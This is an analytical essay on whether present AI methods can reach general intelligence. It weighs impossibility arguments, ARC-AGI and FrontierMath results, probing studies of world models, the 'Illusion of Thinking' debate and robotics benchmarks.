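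Many neuroscientists agree with part of his diagnosis. Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, note that brains, unlike LLMs, keep learning over seconds, hours and years, and strengthen memories during sleep. They also hypothesise that general intelligence needs a body, partly because the only agreed examples have one. That is weak evidence, because those examples also share features that general intelligence presumably doesn't need, such as digestion.

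### The Bitter Lesson objection

Richard Sutton thinks researchers who add structure by hand are still ignoring his Bitter Lesson. He told Nature that adding "a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake".

Marcus replied in 2020 that Sutton's examples, such as Go and speech recognition, come from closed domains, whereas common sense is open-ended. That argument is weaker now because LLMs have since made great progress on the open-ended questions Marcus had in mind. A better defence of symbolic methods is that some of them scale well. Search is one of the two methods Sutton recommends, and AlphaProof combines it with reinforcement learning on millions of problems, learning its own strategies within rules of logic that people supplied.

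Chollet can make the same defence, since a program search can use any amount of computing power. The objection applies mainly to operations that people write by hand, and systems like DreamCoder need fewer of those. But more compute helps little when each extra step multiplies the search by 100, so his case depends on how well the network can learn to guide the search.

Zhu's work is the most open to criticism, because his team decides in advance which hidden aspects of the world matter. He can answer that evolution also gave animals much built-in structure, and that copying it may take less compute than repeating evolution's search. Zeng can make the same argument for spikes, but he first has to show that they matter to intelligence and are not just how living cells happen to send signals. Goertzel's supporters argue that integrated systems never had enough compute for a fair test, and Hyperon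 can spread its work over many machines. They still need to show that Hyperon improves with more compute.

Byrnes mostly agrees with Sutton. He also wants a general algorithm that learns nearly everything from experience, and the Bitter Lesson doesn't imply that the transformer is the last such algorithm. His practical difficulty is that investors in LLMs can look at a curve showing how much LLMs have improved so far with each tenfold increase in compute, but no one can draw that curve for an undiscovered algorithm.

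## The view that no present method can produce AGI

Byrnes and the other researchers described so far assume that some route to AGI exists. Some critics think they can prove otherwise. People often cite their work as proof that AGI is impossible, but it contains arguments for three different claims:

- *AGI is impossible.* No computer program could ever have general intelligence.
- *Learning it from data is infeasible.* A suitable program may exist, but finding it from examples would take an astronomical amount of time.
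- *Nobody can certify it.* A machine might be generally intelligent, but no procedure could reliably confirm this for every machine.

### Landgrebe and Smith's argument from complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, defend the case for impossibility that they first made in a 2022 book. It has four steps:

1. A computer runs algorithms, and an algorithm carries out a mathematical model.
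2. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, namely the human body in its natural and social surroundings. Such a system evolves, never settles into equilibrium, and has no fixed set of possible states.
3. Mathematics can model complex systems only partially and for limited purposes.
4. Therefore no program can reproduce the behaviour of human intelligence.

The formal part of the argument is about ergodicity. In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith borrow a gamble from Ole Peters in which this fails. In each round, a player's money is equally likely to grow by half or to shrink by 40 per cent. The average over all players rises by 5 per cent a round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a player who wins one round and loses the next has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of what she started with. After 100 rounds,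 players who began with $100 have about $13,000 on average, because a few have won very large sums, while the typical player has about 50 cents.

They think human life is non-ergodic in a much deeper way, because conversations and societies keep producing situations unlike earlier ones. Learning theory guarantees that a model with low training error will do well on new cases only if they come from the same distribution as the training data, so the guarantee doesn't hold if the distribution keeps changing.

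That is true, but the lack of a guarantee doesn't mean the model will fail. The gamble is also non-ergodic, yet a few lines of code simulate it perfectly. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the gamble is far simpler than a real complex system. Their case therefore depends on the claim that real complex systems lack recurring patterns for a model to learn. This is hard to accept for human behaviour as a whole, since grammar, arithmetic and most office routines recur constantly.

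### Their answers to the objections

One objection relies on the universal approximation theorem, according to which a large enough network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded range of inputs as closely as desired. If intelligent behaviour is such a function, some network can produce it. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the theorem doesn't show that training would find the right weights. They also doubt that intelligent behaviour is a fixed function with a bounded range of inputs. Their point about training is correct, and it is enough to show that the objection doesn't prove AGI is achievable.

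A deeper objection uses the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, which holds that a universal quantum computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. The brain is a physical system, the argument goes, so a computer could simulate it. Landgrebe and Smith, who are materialists, agree that the brain is physical. They reply that the principle is an unproven conjecture, and that it helps only someone who already has the brain's equations and starting state. That would require describing roughly 10^26 interacting particles and everything they exchange with their surroundings.

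This answers the view that the principle makes AGI likely. But it also weakens their claim, because they now deny only that people could obtain the model, not that a computer could run it. A brain keeps working while its temperature shifts and its cells replace their molecules, so many microscopic states must produce the same intelligence. A useful simulation therefore probably wouldn't need the exact state of every particle, though nobody knows how much detail it would need.

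Landgrebe and Smith add that even a perfect simulation of one brain would not predict an open environment. But it wouldn't need to in order to match the person whose brain it copied, since that person couldn't predict the environment either.

They also deny that rising benchmark scores show general ability, arguing that leaked answers and selective reporting have inflated the scores. They concede that a flawed test doesn't show that the ability is missing. They predict that machines will fail on fresh tests containing token sequences absent from their training data. Taken literally, this prediction is already false, because almost any long prompt is such a sequence and machines handle many of them well. If they mean unfamiliar kinds of problem, experiments can settle the question.

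### Does building a mind require modelling the brain?

Landgrebe and Smith define intelligence as the brain's ability to respond well to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation". The brain does this without a complete mathematical model of the world, so a machine may not need one either. To rule out AGI, they must show that a machine has to reproduce the brain's workings.

Proponents of this view argue that intelligence depends on the whole system, because intoxication or damage to one part of the brain can impair thought. This shows that brains need their parts, but other designs may not need the same ones. A horse with a broken leg can't pull a plough, but a tractor can pull one without legs. AlphaZero plays chess better than any grandmaster, and nobody modelled a grandmaster's brain to build it. Evolution produced the brain itself through variation and selection, without any model.

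Defenders of this view can reply that evolution worked on living bodies, whereas a trained network is a mathematical model and has the limits of one. But the network only has to be good enough at the tasks, not a complete model of a person. The argument doesn't settle whether partial models can be good enough at nearly all cognitive tasks, which is what everyone else disagrees about.

Landgrebe and Smith also argue that nobody could ever supply training data for practical skills that people exercise without being aware of how they do it. But V-JEPA 2 learned to move a robot arm from recordings of people steering one, and those recordings are data about a very simple skill of this kind. Reinforcement learning can also build a skill through practice, without any record of how people do it.

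### The theorem that learning human behaviour is intractable

The argument for infeasibility accepts much that Landgrebe and Smith reject. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) grant that human thought is a form of computation, and therefore that a program with humanlike behaviour exists. They then try to prove that nobody could find such a program from data in a realistic amount of time.

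They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data and can use any machine-learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Her data are pairs of a situation s and a human behaviour b, drawn from a distribution D. She must find a program A, small enough for her computer's memory, that satisfies:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s is the set that people might show in situation s, and n is the length of the situation's description in bits. If people might show 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours in each situation, random choice succeeds 1 per cent of the time, and A has to do only slightly better. The margin ε(n) may shrink as descriptions get longer, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. With a margin of 1/n² and descriptions 100 bits long, a success rate of 1.01 per cent would be enough. Dr. Ingenia's method may fail on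 most attempts, as long as its chance of success isn't negligible.

Van Rooij's team call this problem AI-by-Learning and prove that it is intractable. On the standard assumption that the hardest problems of this kind have no fast solution, the time any method needs must eventually outgrow every fixed power of n. An exponential such as 2ⁿ grows this way. For n = 100, 2ⁿ is about 10^30 steps, while n³ is a million.

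The proof works by reduction, which means showing that a fast solution to one problem would give a fast solution to another that is already known to be hard. The known problem is called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives samples (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some small, efficient program predicts y from x perfectly, or no small program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that working out which is true is intractable. Now suppose that Dr. Ingenia has a fast learning method. She could use it as follows:

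1. She takes any case of Perfect-vs-Chance and treats each x as a situation and each y as the behaviour.
2. She runs her method on the samples to get a program.
3. She tests the program on new samples, repeats the whole process several times, and keeps the best program.
4. If that program clearly beats chance, a perfect program must exist, because the promise rules out anything in between. If it doesn't, she concludes that there is none.

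With 10,000 new samples, a program that only guesses would get about 5,000 right, give or take 100, so a score of 5,500 would leave no real doubt that a program was doing more than guessing. She would then have a fast solution to a problem that has no fast solution, so, according to the proof, her fast learning method can't exist.

van Rooij and colleagues draw strong conclusions from this. Anyone who calls AGI inevitable must have a feasible way of finding it, they argue, and the theorem rules that out. They expect AI systems built in the next few decades to be "decoys" that seem human in casual use and go wrong in a vast number of other situations. They don't think engineers could build a mind piece by piece either, because a fast way to make the parts and join them would be a fast way to make the whole.

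### Guerzhoy's reply

The weak point is the first step of the reduction, where Dr. Ingenia applies her method to *any* case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that D starts as the distribution of human behaviour, but the proof treats it as any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. A method that learns human behaviour might fail on Hirahara's samples, in which case it would not solve Perfect-vs-Chance and there would be no contradiction.

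A dinner party shows why a problem can be hard in general but easy when it has the right structure. The host has a list of conditions and wants to know whether some choice of guests meets all of them. Suppose there are three conditions:

- Ann or Bob must come.
- If Ann comes, Carl must come.
- Bob and Carl can't both come.

If the host invites Ann, she must invite Carl and leave out Bob, and all three conditions hold. When every condition involves at most two people, each choice forces the next in this way. The host follows the chain until it ends or reaches a contradiction. If it ends without a contradiction, she can keep those choices permanently. Otherwise, she tries the opposite choice for the first person. A party with 100 possible guests takes at most 200 such trials, although there are about 10^30 possible guest lists.

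But a condition such as "Ann, Bob or Carl must come" breaks the chain, because leaving out Ann doesn't determine which of the other two should come. The guesses then multiply, and no known method is fast in every case. Computer scientists call the general problem satisfiability, and they call the version with at most two people per condition 2-SAT. The difficulty of satisfiability in general doesn't make the host's three conditions hard to meet. Guerzhoy uses 2-SAT to make the same point about human behaviour, which has a lot of structure. Chess players follow the rules of chess, for example, and people rarely write random strings of letters.

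He also shows that the proof would rule out things computers already do. Its mathematics would be the same if the task were classifying photographs in the ImageNet collection, which neural networks have done well since 2012. The proof would also apply to the trivial task of sorting pictures by whether their average brightness is above or below a fixed value.

Defenders of the theorem could reply that people can follow any algorithm, including a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody could learn it from examples. Part of human behaviour would then be unlearnable. Guerzhoy answers that people need pen and paper for such calculations, and that a model could learn much more easily from the written steps. The training data may also include code for the algorithm.

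His other objection concerns inductive bias, a learning method's built-in tendency to find some patterns more easily than others. Convolution, for example, helps a network learn quickly from natural images. A summary of a talk by van Rooij on the Dutch site Neerlandistiek (2024) gives the theorem with the condition "without additional assumptions on the class of models". A good inductive bias is such an assumption. Children presumably have one, since they learn to behave like people from far fewer examples than an LLM needs.

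Guerzhoy is right that the theorem doesn't establish what the paper claims. The theorem shows that no fast method can learn every distribution of this kind, which few computer scientists would find surprising. Van Rooij's team describe their result as a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task, because they gave Dr. Ingenia favourable conditions. But they also made her task harder by requiring her method to work on any distribution. Guerzhoy doesn't claim that human behaviour is learnable, and he thinks a sound proof either way would first need a precise definition of "human-like".

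### What it would mean to certify AGI

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, asks whether anyone could prove that a system is AGI. He defines AGI relative to a set of tasks, how often each task comes up, a scoring method, and limits on time, memory and other resources. The system must meet nine conditions, including breadth, learning new tasks quickly, and accurately estimating its own chance of success. Breadth, for example, might require a score of at least 0.8 on 95 per cent of tasks.

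He first proves that whether a system qualifies depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose a system fails 4 per cent of the time and the limit is 5 per cent. It stops qualifying if a little over 1 per cent of the mix is replaced with tasks it always fails. Majumdar claims in his abstract that "arbitrarily small" changes can have this effect, but that is true only for a system already at the limit. A system that never failed on the original mix would still have enough breadth after a change of up to 5 per cent.

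Majumdar's result on certification relies on Rice's theorem, which concerns properties of what a program does rather than how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no procedure can correctly tell them apart in every case. Suppose someone had a perfect certifier and one program known to be AGI. She could write a program that first searches for an odd perfect number, which mathematicians have sought for centuries, and behaves like the AGI only if it finds one. By running the certifier on this program, she would learn whether the search ever ends. She could do the same with any other computation, but Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can always determine whether a computation ends.

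Rice's theorem may not apply to Majumdar's systems, because it concerns programs that can run forever and his have limited time. A system still searching when its time ran out would fail, and a tester could in principle discover this by running it.

Even if Majumdar's proof is sound, it can't show that AGI is impossible to build, because it assumes that at least one system meets the definition. If none could, a certifier that always answered "no" would always be right. Majumdar says he isn't arguing against progress in AI. Others do treat a formal limit as proof that AGI can't be built. For example, the forum post *The Infinite Choice Barrier* calls AGI "formally impossible" because any algorithm must do badly on some problem, but people do badly on some problems too.

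Majumdar also concludes that a system can't improve itself by a process that depends on certifying each successor as AGI. But the labs don't need such a process, because they compare each new model with the old one on a set of tests. Those tests can mislead them, but they don't have to give the right answer for every possible program. His complaint that AGI forecasts mean little unless they specify the tasks is more useful, since a small change in a survey's wording shifted AI researchers' forecasts by decades.

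### If the premises held

If Landgrebe and Smith's premises held, no computer program would ever be AGI, whether its developers used LLMs, world models, symbolic methods or a simulated brain. Their argument doesn't rule out general intelligence in something that isn't a computer, such as nerve tissue grown by engineers.

If human behaviour were as hard to learn as the worst distributions in van Rooij's proof, no lab could produce a humanlike mind by training on examples, however much compute it used. But a machine could still match people's results without behaving like them. AlphaZero, for example, wins at chess without playing like a person.

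If Majumdar's premises held, a lab could build AGI without anyone having a general procedure to confirm that it was AGI. This would prolong arguments about whether AGI existed, but it wouldn't delay its development.

Landgrebe and Smith's argument would rule out any later program as well, and van Rooij's theorem covers learning methods that don't exist yet, so neither would support the more modest view that today's methods will fail but some later invention will succeed. Sceptics who hold that view have to argue from what current systems get wrong.

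## Whether current models can solve problems unlike their training data

Sceptics who base their case on the failures of current systems mostly point to weak generalisation, meaning that the systems do well on familiar kinds of problem and badly on new ones. If generalisation improves with scale, the labs can expect larger models to cope with new jobs and new science. Otherwise, more compute will produce systems that have been trained on more material but have the same weakness. Sutskever, LeCun, Sutton and Marcus explain this weakness differently, but they all expect it to persist if the labs only make models bigger.

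Problems can be more or less unlike the training data, so both sides can cite the same result as evidence. Nobody has ever written down the product of most pairs of eight-digit numbers, so a model that multiplies two of them has solved a new problem, but one of a very familiar type. A game invented last week is less familiar, though it still has turns, pieces and walls. A physics problem that needs a concept nobody has yet is much less familiar, and success at multiplication is almost no evidence that a model could solve it.

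### Three generations of ARC-AGI

François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to measure how well a system learns something new. Each puzzle in the first set, released in 2019, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to another grid. GPT-3 solved none of the puzzles in 2020, and GPT-4o solved 5 per cent in 2024, so four years of larger pretraining runs had barely helped. In December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3, which reasoned at length before answering, scored 75.7 per cent, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much compute. OpenAI had trained it on three quarters of the public practice puzzles. The rules allowed this, but it made the test more familiar to the model.

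ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. Its puzzles often combine several rules or make a rule depend on context. For example, a shape's colour might determine which way it moves. ARC Prize, the non-profit that Chollet and Mike Knoop founded to run the tests, tried the puzzles on more than 400 people and kept only the puzzles that at least two people had solved within two attempts. In December 2025 ARC Prize reported scores of 37.6 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 4.5, at $2.20 a puzzle, and 54 per cent for a system that the start-up Poetiq had built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro, at $30 a puzzle. By July 2026 Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

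Some of this progress probably came from familiarity with the format. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think in late 2025, the prompt presented the grids as digits and mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The model nevertheless called 3 green and 6 magenta in its reasoning, the colours ARC uses for those digits. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) concedes that even a carefully made fixed set of puzzles can become vulnerable once developers produce training data aimed at it.

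ARC Prize responded by replacing the puzzles with games in ARC-AGI-3, which *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes as the first major change of format since 2019. Players get no instructions and have to learn the controls, the rules and the goal by playing. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. ARC Prize counts actions as well as wins, because a player who understands a game needs fewer actions to win.

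| Version | What the solver must do | Leading models at or soon after release | Best listed score, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Infer a rule from a few example grids | 0% | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | Combine rules, or choose between them by context | Under 5% | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Discover a game's rules and goal by playing it | 0.26% | 100% |

The launch figures for ARC-AGI-3 made the gap between humans and AI look wider than it was. ARC Prize (2026) announced that humans scored 100 per cent and frontier AI 0.26 per cent. The human figure means that people can solve every game, but OpenAI later estimated from the logs of the public games that the average human tester would have scored 48 per cent. The scoring was also severe. At launch, ARC Prize squared the ratio of human to machine actions, so a model that took ten times as many actions as the human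 benchmark to finish a level got 1 per cent.

### Astra's two scores

GPT-6 Astra's scores of 62.7 and 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 came from two harnesses on the same day in September 2026. The standard harness is the same for every company's models. It lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own memory features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarise a long history instead of cutting off the oldest part. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores and total costs for several levels of reasoning effort, including these:

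| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better in the adapter with reasoning switched off than in the standard harness with maximum reasoning. With reasoning off, there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve, so a better record of the game itself probably explains much of the gain.

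The adapter contains no hints about the games. It lets the model remember its recent play, whereas the standard harness gives it only its own short notes before each move. The ability to work out the games was therefore in Astra's weights, and the standard harness often prevented the model from using it. But choosing what to write down is also an ability, and ARC Prize keeps the two results separate because they measure different things. It thinks a future AGI should manage with notes alone.

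Good software alone was not enough for a near-perfect score. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that much the same memory features raised an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent on the public games, far short of Astra's 99.9 per cent on the hidden ones. The fair comparison is on the hidden games in the standard harness, where Sol scored 7.8 per cent and Astra 62.7. Many people instead compared Sol's 7.8 with Astra's 99.9, which mixes an improvement in the model with a change of harness.

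The episode also weakens an earlier diagnosis that models make systematic reasoning errors. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize wrote a winning strategy for each public game and used coding agents to compare it with the models' recorded reasoning. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported the conclusions from 160 such runs. OpenAI saw similar confusion in Sol's attempts in the same harness, but traced much of it to the discarded reasoning, so apparent reasoning errors in a log can result from missing memory.

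Other labs have since caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46 per cent in October, followed in November by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100. If these scores come from the developers' own harnesses, as their closeness to 99.9 suggests, they show that rivals have matched Astra, not that anyone has improved on 62.7. Smaller models lag far behind, with Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scoring 96.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7 on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55 on ARC-AGI-3. Skill at the older puzzles evidently carries over poorly to the games, although the harness may explain part of the drop.

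On its face, Astra's result is evidence against the view that LLMs cannot learn the rules of an unfamiliar game. Astra also did well on efficiency, which is central to Chollet's definition of intelligence. At maximum effort in the adapter, it used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96 per cent of levels. Its notes described each game's mechanics in a compact notation of its own, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", which gives some support to those who favour symbolic approaches to AI.

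The best alternative explanation is that the new games were of a familiar kind. Twenty-five examples had been public since March, and a lab can generate thousands more and train on them. Leading labs don't publish their training tasks, so outsiders can't tell how much of this they did. The games are also deterministic and have fixed goals. ARC Prize calls the result a step change but says it does not make Astra AGI.

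### What models learn about Othello and New York

A test score can't show whether a model understands a situation or has found a shortcut, so some researchers look inside the model. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a small transformer on lists of moves from Othello, a game in which players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip their opponent's. The model never saw a board or the rules. It learned to predict legal moves with an error rate of 0.01 per cent, against 93 per cent for the same network before training. When the training data left out every game that began with one particular move out of the four possible openings, the error rate on those games was still only 0.02 per cent.

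They then trained a second network, called a probe, to read the contents of each square from the numbers inside the model. It was wrong about only 1.7 per cent of squares. This would not prove that the model used the information, so they altered the internal numbers to change the colour of one disc. The model's predictions changed to match the altered board, even when no legal game could produce that board.

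A follow-up paper, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023), found that the model records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, rather than whether it is black or white. When discs are labelled this way, a much simpler probe can read the model's internal board, and researchers can edit that board by adding a single list of numbers to the model's activations. *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics* (2024) reported that the model works out the board by applying many narrow rules, each for a particular pattern of squares, instead of one general procedure for flipping discs. Such rules can be accurate on nearly every board that comes up in play and still fail on others.

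*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxi rides. The models almost always gave a legal next turn, and they usually found a valid route between pairs of places that were not paired in the training data. The study also tested whether the models kept track of their location. Two routes that end at the same corner allow the same onward turns, but the models often allowed a turn after one route and ruled it out after the other. The map that best fitted a model's output had streets running in impossible directions and crossing over one another. Forcing detours at about 1 per cent of turns reduced one model's share of valid routes from nearly 100 per cent to under 70 per cent.

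The Othello and taxi studies are compatible, though Transformer presents them as mixed evidence. Vafa's team also ran their tests on Othello. A model trained on random games passed almost perfectly, while one trained on games between champions did very badly. Random play reaches many kinds of positions, so a model can predict the next move in all of them only by tracking something close to the true board. Champions and taxi drivers make sensible choices, which a model can predict well using shortcuts that fail in unusual situations. Similarly, taxi models trained on random wandering did much better than those trained on efficient routes.

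An LLM's training data covers some subjects more broadly than others, so one would expect it to have a sound internal model of, say, Python lists and an incoherent one of a rare kind of machinery, while writing about both equally fluently. A model can also predict physical motion accurately without having a sound internal model of the physics. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted positions very accurately. When they trained it further to give the force on each planet, its answers did not follow Newton's law of gravity, and the formula that best fitted them differed from one sample of solar systems to the next.

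These were small models trained on a single kind of data, and nobody can check a leading LLM's internal model of the whole world in this way. The small models show that a next-token predictor can form an accurate internal model, contrary to the strongest sceptical claims, but can also predict well without one.

### *The Illusion of Thinking* and the replies

In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, questioned whether the long reasoning that models write out is really reasoning. It tested models on four puzzles whose difficulty could be raised step by step, including the Tower of Hanoi and a river-crossing problem. Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models on the easiest versions. Reasoning models did better on harder ones, but beyond a certain difficulty both scored zero. As the reasoning models approached that difficulty, they wrote less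 reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi did not help.

Alex Lawsen, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which he wrote partly as a joke and listed an AI model as co-author. He made three objections:

- *Output limits.* A tower of n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. At about ten tokens a move, 15 disks need over 300,000 tokens, and the models had at most 64,000. Some outputs stated that they were stopping to avoid an excessively long list.
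- *Impossible puzzles.* The river-crossing problem has no solution for six or more pairs of travellers with a boat that holds three. Apple's scoring counted those cases as failures.
- *The form of the answer.* When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, the models wrote it correctly.

The study was clearly wrong to include impossible puzzles. The output limit explains less of the models' failure, because they began to fail the Tower of Hanoi at around eight to ten disks. Ten disks take 1,023 moves, or about 10,000 tokens, which is well within the limit. The models' ability to write a program that solves the puzzle is also weak evidence that they can solve new problems, since that program appears in many textbooks.

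A better explanation of the collapse is that small errors compound. A model that gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time will complete eight disks 77 per cent of the time and ten disks 36 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per move, it will complete eight disks 8 per cent of the time and ten disks almost never. Scores can therefore drop to zero without any change in how the model reasons. People working without a pencil would also make mistakes in the 1,023 moves that ten disks require, though a person who knew the algorithm would probably not fail so completely.

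*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 replication by Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, attributed the models' failures partly to the models and partly to the tests. Models still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at about eight disks, even when the researchers let them work in stages. But they solved river-crossing puzzles with more than 100 pairs once the researchers used only solvable ones.

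The Apple study therefore found that the models it tested were weak at carrying out long procedures accurately, which is different from failing to understand a new problem. Those models are now old, and a newer one, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved most of the new planning problems that Corrêa and colleagues gave it, even when every name in them was scrambled.

### New mathematics

Research mathematics is a harder test of novelty, because a good problem needs more than a familiar procedure. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of unpublished problems by professional mathematicians, with answers that are hard to guess and that a computer can check. Its hardest part, Tier 4, launched in July 2025 with 50 problems, of which the best model solved about 5 per cent. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version with 43 problems, after finding errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. Astra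 scored 97.6 per cent on this version in September. It later solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems, so leaked answers are a worry. Epoch keeps some problems back as a check. Astra's score of 97.6 per cent means it solved 42 out of 43, so it failed at most one of the problems Epoch kept back. A more serious limitation is that human experts had already solved every problem. A model can also reach a correct number by spotting a pattern, without being able to prove that the pattern holds.

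Open problems avoid this limitation. OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, which dates from the 1970s. The conjecture says that in any network that stays connected when any one link is removed, one can choose loops that together use every link exactly twice. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by a model it had not made public. The same model was behind the company's September claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. TNW's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) lists among the manuscripts a result on where the Riemann zeta function has no zeros and a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture.

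Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, so readers of those don't have to trust the model's logic. Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the prose and that the result is new and worth having.

The manuscripts without Lean proofs are unverified until mathematicians have checked them, and OpenAI warns that they could contain errors. At a week each, one specialist would need nearly 14 years to read all 722. The release also doesn't give a success rate, and solving 722 of 1,000 open problems would show much greater ability than solving 722 of a million.

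A problem may also be listed as open only because whoever listed it didn't know of a published solution. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems as open, replied that GPT-5 had found solutions in published papers he hadn't known about. GPT-5 had done a useful literature search, but it had not solved the problems itself.

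Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist who now runs the start-up Unreasonable Labs, thinks LLMs will never get past the gaps in what they have learned. He told the publication Transformer that an LLM is like a net that developers can keep weaving more tightly without closing all the holes. In his view, a model with fixed weights can recombine concepts but not form new ones. His company's system suggested a layered lattice, modelled on a butterfly's wing, as a strong, light and flexible material. But when two Transformer journalists gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same problem, it proposed something similar, and scientists had been publishing on such lattices for decades. The example illustrates how hard it is to show that any idea, whether from a person or an AI, goes beyond what its source had already learned.

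A verified proof of an old conjecture is strong evidence against the claim that LLMs only repeat what they have read, since there was no existing proof for them to read. It is weaker evidence against Cao's view, because mathematicians have solved many great problems by cleverly combining known techniques. They will need time to judge whether any of the new proofs introduces a concept that others want to use.

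### Robots on unfamiliar tasks

Physical tests are more informative about LeCun's view. A robot can be tested in a new room, with a new object or on a new task, and most published successes involve new rooms and objects. Physical Intelligence, an American start-up, trained its model π0.5 partly on recordings from about 100 homes and tested it in other homes (*π0.5*, 2025). The robot could do the familiar chores of tidying kitchens and bedrooms there, though it sometimes failed with unfamiliar drawer handles.

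Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5.2, an LLM not built mainly for robots, controls them much better than earlier versions did, even on tasks for which it was never explicitly trained. RoboDojo, a public benchmark, tests how well a model controls a simulated two-armed robot from camera images. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 per cent, against 29.8 for Astra and 27.6 for Fable 5.1, released about two months earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. It also beat most systems designed specifically for robots. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* describes a video in which the model uses physical robots to solve a puzzle cube, unscrew a bottle cap and draw a picture.

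If this holds up, it counts against the idea that a machine must learn mainly from sensors before it can act sensibly in the world. But the benchmark score comes from a simulation, which leaves out many of the ways real objects slip, bend and jam. A company also chooses which attempts to show in its video. "Never explicitly trained" could still include training on similar movements, and a score of 64.9 per cent is still far from dependable.

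Factory results are more dependable but less relevant to this question. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96 per cent success rate, PYMNTS reports in *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Production lines repeat the same few tasks, so this is evidence of reliability, not adaptability. At that rate, a robot sorting 1,000 parts a shift would also make 40 mistakes that someone would have to fix. Nobody has yet shown a robot learning an unfamiliar building, its equipment and its rules from a few words of instruction, as a new hotel cleaner does in her first week.

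### How to read a test result

Some critics think that even perfect benchmark scores would prove little about general intelligence. In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) draws on AI research, anthropology, law and economics to list 23 properties that he thinks any general intelligence needs. One is symbol grounding, a connection between a system's symbols and the things they stand for. He argues that these properties belong to different levels of description and that none reduces to another, so an advance on one level is not progress on the rest. Rising benchmark scores do not show that a system meets all the requirements, because no benchmark tests them all.

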